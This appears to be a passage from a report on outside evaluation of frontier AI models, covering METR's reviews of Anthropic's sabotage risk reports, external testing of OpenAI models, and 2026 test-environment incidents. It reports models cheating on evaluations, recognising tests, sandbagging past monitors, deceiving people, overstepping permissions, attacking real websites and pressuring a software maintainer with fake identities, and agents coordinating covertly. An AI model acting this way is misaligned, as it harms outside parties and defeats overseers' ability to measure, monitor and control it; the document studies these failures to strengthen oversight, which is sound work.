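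Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best result of the whole review, and METR got it without measuring anything. Anthropic's staff already had the evidence, and they looked at it more carefully because an outsider asked a precise question about something the argument depended on.

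METR also had to trust some claims it couldn't verify directly. Anthropic used estimates of effective compute (the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if algorithms had stayed fixed) to argue that Opus 4 couldn't be dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR had no direct way to check those estimates. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, but one volunteer's account is weak evidence about a whole company. METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

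The main dispute was whether a model could hide bad motives without planning how. Anthropic reasoned that hiding them would take an elaborate strategy, which Opus 4 couldn't devise without writing it down. METR thought a model might learn in training not to mention certain goals, much as it learns other habits. METR called this "instinctual" reasoning.

The same objection weakened Anthropic's evidence from behavioural tests. A model might recognise a test as easily as it recognises a language, and behave well because it is being tested. This problem is known as evaluation awareness. METR thought both possibilities were unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, given the model's limited abilities, but that Anthropic had been too confident in dismissing them. It also complained that Anthropic hadn't shown how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The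 difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might already be able to do these things if there were none.

METR eventually agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points, but some of the remaining issues were new, so the difference between the two counts isn't the number of issues fixed.

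METR also compared the full report with the redacted one, which the public could not do, and reported that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and had reasonable grounds for them. Of the redacted passages, only those on effective compute and on the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment, and Anthropic added some description of their contents at METR's suggestion.

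A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR was in a much stronger position than in its 2023 pilots, when it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. But METR's review came out five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, too late to affect the release decision.

### Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model released in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* again rates the risk "very low but not negligible". It argues that Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It adds that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret would make it very hard for the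 model to do serious harm under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR got the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, including five redacted passages, along with a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions. One covers the report METR received on 11 February, and the other covers Anthropic's 3 March revision. METR recommends reading the earlier version, which shows what METR thought before Anthropic made corrections.

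METR had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough to detect dangerous goals. The model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR also listed bad behaviour found elsewhere. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two. None of this amounted to a dangerous goal, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so it could have missed something worse. METR agreed that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but said it was "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden them.

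The second objection was that Anthropic hadn't established an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

Some of METR's conclusions relied on what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, an experiment in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

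In another case, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The company told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This largely reassured METR, which relied on Anthropic's description of the check.

METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revision. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals could come only from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce such goals. Both major objections remained. Anthropic had improved its reasoning in three weeks, but to answer those objections it needed better evidence, such as a study of how recognising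 a test changes the model's behaviour.

METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence for judging the risk in March, but they couldn't inform Anthropic's decision to release the model in February because they came after it. An external reviewer who relies on such evidence can tell the public that a release turned out well, but can't serve as a check on the next release.

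Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. METR called this a feature of the pilot stage and hoped to limit Anthropic's control to removing sensitive information. METR made only one change under this process, rephrasing a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

A veto could damage readers' trust as much as the withheld alarms in the earlier worked example. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so if the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. This protection is weaker than having no veto, because people still wouldn't have known what METR found.

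### Sixteen employees

METR's next review centred on the survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed the section on automated research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research in key fields. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understood best, as an early indicator for the others.

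Anthropic relied on a survey partly because its tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The higher score doesn't show that the model is equivalent to one, but it meant Anthropic couldn't use the test to rule this out.

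So the company asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, within three months and with improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The answers had changed along the way:

| Stage | Less than a 50% chance | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
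| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic followed up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic first reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Of the five who didn't choose the lowest answer at first, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but one of the five never directly answered the question as intended, and Anthropic counted this person as a no.

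METR had made the same mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had been critical of the survey from the start, but it repeated the error in Anthropic's account because it hadn't yet seen the details. It learned about the missing answer only when Anthropic gave it more information for the later review.

The miscount was easy to correct. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes deeper problems with the survey:

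- **The lowest answer covered too much.** The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was impossible. A 40% chance of being able to replace junior researchers is hard to reconcile with a very low risk.
- **Anthropic followed up in only one direction.** It questioned the people whose answers implied more risk and left the others alone. METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.
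- **The wording hinted at an answer.** The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level, and the introduction said the survey was a main input in ruling that level in or out. The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- **People may be bad at judging this.** METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and they left it sceptical that people can accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. It had even less confidence in their guesses about what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.
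- **The sample was small.** Suppose 18% of comparable staff thought the model met the threshold. A random sample of 15 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

Following up on only one kind of answer distorts a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that 4 of the 16 respondents really think the model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then answer yes, three of them by mistake, and one person who means yes answers no. If the company checks only the yes answers, it corrects the three mistaken ones but misses the mistaken no, so it counts three people instead of four. Checking everyone would have given the right number.

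METR treated the coarse answers and the employees' doubtful judgement as significant issues, and the follow-up, wording and sample size as minor ones. It recommended a larger, more neutral survey that let people give any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%".

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked about full automation and considered only that case. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if a model ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's own survey gives some reason to take this seriously, since the employees' median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. That doesn't mean research as a whole was going twice as fast, and METR's doubts about such estimates apply here too. METR also wanted evidence that AI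 research would be automated before, say, dangerous work in biology, though it thought this likely.

METR had seen the survey questions, an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of how fast its models were improving, and examples of the model's mistakes. This private information made the risk look lower, but METR still didn't think it was enough. In the summary of its original review, published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

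METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic and asked for much more information. Evaluators who only read documents would have lacked this evidence, which let METR accept the conclusion despite the weak argument for it.

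METR wrote its updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would make two small corrections. It expected the company to disclose the missing answer and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word the published report had left out. METR kept its significant objections to the survey and to the wider argument.

### What wasn't in the report

The Frontier Model Forum had warned that reviewers who rely on documents see how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it does work. An example came in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Its filters against bioweapons requests had not been running on the platforms where contractors rated and talked to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with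 its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had access.

METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons. A careful reader would probably have missed the problem anyway, because Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk when it wrote those sections. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging, so the affected conversations never reached reviewers. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it went back through the transcripts, but it said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

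## 2025 and 2026: what external testing adds to in-house testing

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, despite the weak survey behind it, because METR had tested the model itself. By 2026 several outside groups were running their own tests of new models, and OpenAI published their results alongside its own in its system cards. Readers can therefore compare two tests of the same model and judge whether the outside test confirmed, corrected or added to the developer's result.

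### Five outsiders and one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in mid-2026, allows the most comparisons because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model High, but not Critical, in biology and cybersecurity.

| Subject | OpenAI's result | Outsider's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.5% | SecureBio: 53.5% |
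| Short hacking challenges | 96.7% | AISI: 95.0% |
| Attack on a weakly defended simulated company network | No equivalent test | AISI: success in 7 of 10 attempts |
| Unknown flaws in real products | Credible leads, but no complete critical exploit | Irregular: success on 19 of 197 challenges, none in the hardest tier |

SecureBio supplied OpenAI's virology questions, so the close match between their scores mainly shows that OpenAI ran the test properly and reported it honestly. If the questions measure the wrong skill, both scores are misleading in the same way. SecureBio added more by giving the model, Sol, a long scientific project to plan and carry out. It concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so it doesn't cover the experts in SecureBio's finding.

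The agreement on short hacking challenges is less informative than it looks because both scores are near the maximum, and two tests that are too easy will agree about any strong model. AISI's simulated network and Irregular's challenges, which use current commercial software and hardware, were harder. AISI found Sol stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, while Irregular found it level or slightly ahead. Luck may account for some of this difference. Sol broke into AISI's network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5, but if the two models were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about 7% of the time.

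None of these results contradicts OpenAI's ratings, but outsiders may correct a developer in ways that the final system card barely shows. Four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month looking for ways round Sol's safeguards. OpenAI let them see how its monitoring system classified their attempts, which a real attacker couldn't see. OpenAI says it fixed, before launch, everything they found. Anyone who counts only the disagreements left in a published card will therefore underestimate how often outsiders get something changed.

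### METR's three answers

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. For example, Sol had exploited bugs in the test environment to find the answer that the scoring program checked for.

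| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the scoring of cheating matters. A model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. At 70%, the model still succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks in the set, so estimating its time horizon requires extrapolating to longer tasks that it has not attempted.

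METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR relied partly on OpenAI's own evidence, its agreement with OpenAI is weak confirmation.

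METR's more useful contribution was its account of how the measurement had failed. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that number might have thought the new model unremarkable. In its system card, OpenAI links to METR's post and acknowledges that the result wasn't robust, but leaves all three estimates out of its own summary.

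The testers' results also differed on whether cheating was getting worse. METR detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. OpenAI also found more of some kinds of misbehaviour in Sol than in GPT-5.5 in its in-house experiments, and attributed the increase mostly to Sol's greater persistence. But in AISI's hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect the rate, so these results may all be correct for their own tests. A single tester would probably have reported a trend too confidently.

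METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its web page *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it compared them with. Apollo thus confirmed that the risk had not become dramatically worse, which is a weaker claim than that the models are safe.

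Apollo also reported how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. A GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a version saved during training) did this in 43% of samples, and Sol did it in 16%. The lower rate may not be an improvement. Apollo warned that Sol might simply have become less likely to write down what it had noticed.

The two readings give different estimates of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all samples. If it recognises 16% of tests, it misbehaves in about 1.2% of the remaining samples (1% ÷ 0.84). If it recognises 43% but mentions only some of them, the rate is about 1.8% (1% ÷ 0.57). The correction is modest at these levels, but a model that recognises 95% of tests would misbehave 20 times as often as the testers observed.

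Apollo's method depends on models writing down their reasoning, and OpenAI's in-house team had evidence on how far that reasoning could be trusted. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model was worse than its predecessors at following instructions to change how its reasoning looked. In the longest samples, it succeeded only 0.2% of the time. This gave outsiders some reason to trust the reasoning they read. They had less reason to trust it in OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it.

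Apollo found that Astra, at a high reasoning setting, showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, according to Forkast, a trade news site. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI had found that Astra left more out of its reasoning.

Apollo added most clearly to a developer's own results when it tested Meta's model Muse Spark. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta describes low rates of deception in its own tests. Apollo found that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Meta's scores were wrong. Meta included Apollo's finding in the report, did a follow-up analysis and released the model.

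An evaluator that can decline to give a verdict is more useful to readers than one that always publishes something reassuring. Apollo has sometimes declined, as it did in February 2026, when it provided no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo gives no reason in its list, but Apollo Research (2026) later named Opus 4.6 among the models that had speculated about being in a test.

### The UK institute and the "Critical" rating

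AISI provided the strongest confirmation of a developer's result in this period. By early August 2026, OpenAI had announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached critical hacking ability in the company's own safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). On 1 December, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

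AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a weak path for the model to find. For Zero Energy, AISI worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, to build a network that followed many good defensive practices and had no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

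| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were also consistent with OpenAI's rating of that model as High but not Critical. AISI's test divided the three models the same way OpenAI had, even though OpenAI had used different tests.

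OpenAI's browser test addressed one of the two ways to reach Critical, exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems. Zero Energy is closer to the other, planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A problem with one test, such as Astra remembering a flaw from its training data, would be unlikely to affect the other.

People normally worry that a developer will understate a model's dangers, but a company might also exaggerate its model's power to gain publicity. The confirmation answered that suspicion too, which OpenAI's statement about its own browser experiment couldn't do. AISI had no product to sell, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

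The result has limits. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so members of the public would not have access to the same ability. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch, but published nothing until after that launch. OpenAI may have used the early result in deciding on safeguards, but customers learned of it too late to help them decide whether to trust the model at launch.

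### When a second test helps

Apollo's 2023 case for several independent audits depends on how far their mistakes overlap, and a short formula covers partial overlap as well. Say that each of two tests misses a dangerous model with probability *p*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both tests always miss the same models. The chance that both miss is:

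P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For tests that each miss 20% of dangerous models, *p*² is 0.04 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16.

| Correlation between misses | Calculation | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% |

A mediocre second test can be more useful than a good one whose mistakes overlap with the first test's. If the in-house team misses 20% of dangerous models and an outside evaluator misses 40%, but their misses are independent, 8% of dangerous models get past both (0.2 × 0.4). If the outside evaluator also misses only 20%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the in-house team's, 12% get past both.

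Help from a developer, such as the guide OpenAI gave METR to setting up its software for testing Sol, makes an outsider better at elicitation but may also lead it to overlook the same things as the developer. This complicates the usual advice to share more with outsiders. Suppose the developer's tests miss 20% of dangerous models. If its help halved an outsider's miss rate from 40% to 20% but raised the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5, the share of dangerous models that both miss would rise from 8% to 12%. An outsider could avoid this by running some tests in its own way before looking at the developer's.

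Nobody has published the correlation for real in-house and external tests. To estimate it, both teams would need to test a set of models that someone else knows to be dangerous, and few such models exist. The cases above suggest that the correlation is high when two teams use SecureBio's questions, because both share any mistake in the questions. It is probably lower between OpenAI's browser test and Zero Energy.

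Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem because they can fool both in-house and external evaluators. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, adding another evaluator with a similar-looking test won't help much. In April 2026, AISI showed how much a model can detect by putting an AI agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that separates a program from other systems. According to AISI, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's countermeasures.

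Repeating the same test can still be very useful for verification. SecureBio's virology score makes it hard to believe that OpenAI invented its own score, though it gives little evidence about whether OpenAI chose the right questions. An outsider should test differently from the developer when looking for hidden dangers, but may do better to copy the test exactly when checking the developer's honesty.

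### What outsiders can afford

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If the median costs are typical, the two models' 23 successful runs cost only about $7,000 in model usage. Most of the expense was the people who built the network, and AISI now needs them to build a harder one. According to the UK government, AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world. Few other external evaluators could spend five months on a test that might stay useful for only one generation of models.

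External evaluators compete for staff with the companies they test. OpenAI's advertised salary of more than half a million dollars for a head of Preparedness is far more than a civil service or most nonprofits can pay. Some people will accept less money for independence or a public mission, but an evaluator can still lose an experienced researcher to a developer much more easily than it can replace one.

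METR relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does use free model access and computing credits from them. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and long tests can use enormous numbers of tokens. A donor could cover this cost for a public model. But nobody can buy access to an unreleased model that its developer doesn't want to share, so METR would still depend on developers even if it had unlimited money.

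The amount of free access external evaluators get affects their results. AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks. Yet Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Their scores may therefore reflect the usage limit as much as the model's ability. Developers' own teams work at a much larger scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks against Sol's safeguards, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

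SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the model's release, using versions that differed slightly from the final one. A week may be enough for a set of questions, but it leaves little time to follow up a surprising result. Some tests also take longer to run. GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, for example, took nearly two days.

Harder hacking tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, told Axios that someone had asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular test, using serious software flaws that nobody had published. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about the flaws from people who trade in them, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The team would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would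 cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws itself, which is roughly how Irregular's challenges with real products work. This saves money but makes failure harder to interpret. If a model finds nothing in an ordinary product, there may have been nothing to find, whereas a tester who has bought a flaw knows it is there.

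Apollo has taken a more commercial route. Since announcing in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it has also sold products for monitoring AI systems. The income could pay for better evaluations and make Apollo less dependent on donors. But a company that sells monitoring benefits when people worry about scheming, and it also has reason to stay on good terms with developers that might become customers. These incentives push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

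Apollo's published record doesn't show it being lenient with developers. It reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. But of the 16 entries in its list of system-card assessments, 12 concern OpenAI, three Anthropic, one Meta and none Google DeepMind, so most of this work would end if OpenAI stopped inviting Apollo. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, made the same point about voluntary access in general, telling Axios that "you have to stay on their good side".

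### Contractors

Developers also use specialist companies. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked on Anthropic's cyber evaluations of Claude 4 in 2025 and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. A company like this can build expensive test systems once and use them for several developers. It also gets to know its clients' models. OpenAI says that its long relationships with red-teaming organisations save those organisations from starting from scratch on every new model.

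Irregular publishes its own accounts of its testing, so readers can partly check the results OpenAI reports. The totals for Sol in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* match those in OpenAI's system card. But even one contractor's results can be hard to compare over time. On Irregular's Hard challenges with real products, OpenAI's card gives Sol a success rate of 5%, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Sol 17% and Astra 39%. Astra's rate is nearly eight times Sol's older score but only a little more than twice the newer one. Changes in the challenges or the elicitation could explain the difference between Sol's two scores. Whatever the cause, readers need scores from the same round of testing to compare the two models.

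When several developers share a contractor, they can also share its mistakes. That happened in the summer of 2026.

### When the test environment fails

On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its hacking tests. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. The made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then operated the site using login details it had found. OpenAI (2026) said that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data, paused the tests and began an audit. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

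AISI had discovered a more serious incident the day before. It was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. Internet access was on so that models could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these, a model acted without permission against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused.

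AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and found no resulting harm. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. The figures are a poor basis for ranking the models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

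AISI stressed that no model had broken out of its sandbox. The institute had opened the internet connection itself and had not told the models how they could use it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though other runs without this mistake went wrong too. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

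OpenAI's own models had also escaped one of the company's test environments that month and attacked Hugging Face, so outside testers were not the only careless ones. But each outside tester adds another place where a dangerous model runs with its safeguards off, and another security system the developer has to trust. This gives developers a legitimate reason to limit access, though they can also use it as an excuse. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Evaluators need some of those permissions to find out what a model can do.

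AISI published its account within about a week, naming the models and its own mistakes, and said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. It also designed a test based on the accident. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations gave AISI new information about a model's behaviour without putting a real software project at risk.

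The incidents also weaken the case for concentrating outside testing in the days before a release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a capable, misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. Outside evaluators who receive the model a week before launch have missed that period.

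## 2026: evaluators working inside the companies

An outsider needs access to things that exist only inside the company to examine a model during training or internal use. In February 2026 METR began assessing developers as whole organisations. It looked at which models their staff were using, how closely the developers monitored those models, and how quickly better ones were coming. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. They saw far more than METR had seen in its 2023 pilots, but Anthropic could still decide how much of the evidence they published.

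### Four companies, one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the AI agents that staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model.

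METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

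On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

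Part of this conclusion depended on facts that METR could not have learned by questioning the models. METR thought that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies had told it that, given their architecture, none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. METR said this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

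The four companies had no right to approve the public report, a clear improvement on Anthropic's veto over METR's earlier reviews. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any time before approving the use of its information.

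The silent exit limits what readers can conclude about the industry. Suppose ten companies join a project like this, and the two with serious problems leave before publication. Even if the report were right about the remaining eight, readers would think the industry was safer than it is. They couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and it said this had influenced both the offer of a silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That could be ordinary good practice. It would be a bias only if METR was more willing to keep equally weak claims that flattered a company, which readers have no way to check.

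METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have been its biggest concession. It had studied four developers' best internal models at about the same time, and anyone comparing developers needs that kind of evidence and can't get it from system cards.

### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff spent three weeks in 2026 testing the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and another three weeks doing so at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These tests looked for potential problems, but at OpenAI, METR and Redwood also investigated something that had already gone wrong.

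The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Faults in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have sought information about how the scoring program worked.

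On 28 July, METR published an outline of how outsiders could investigate this kind of incident. The following evening, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR began work at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

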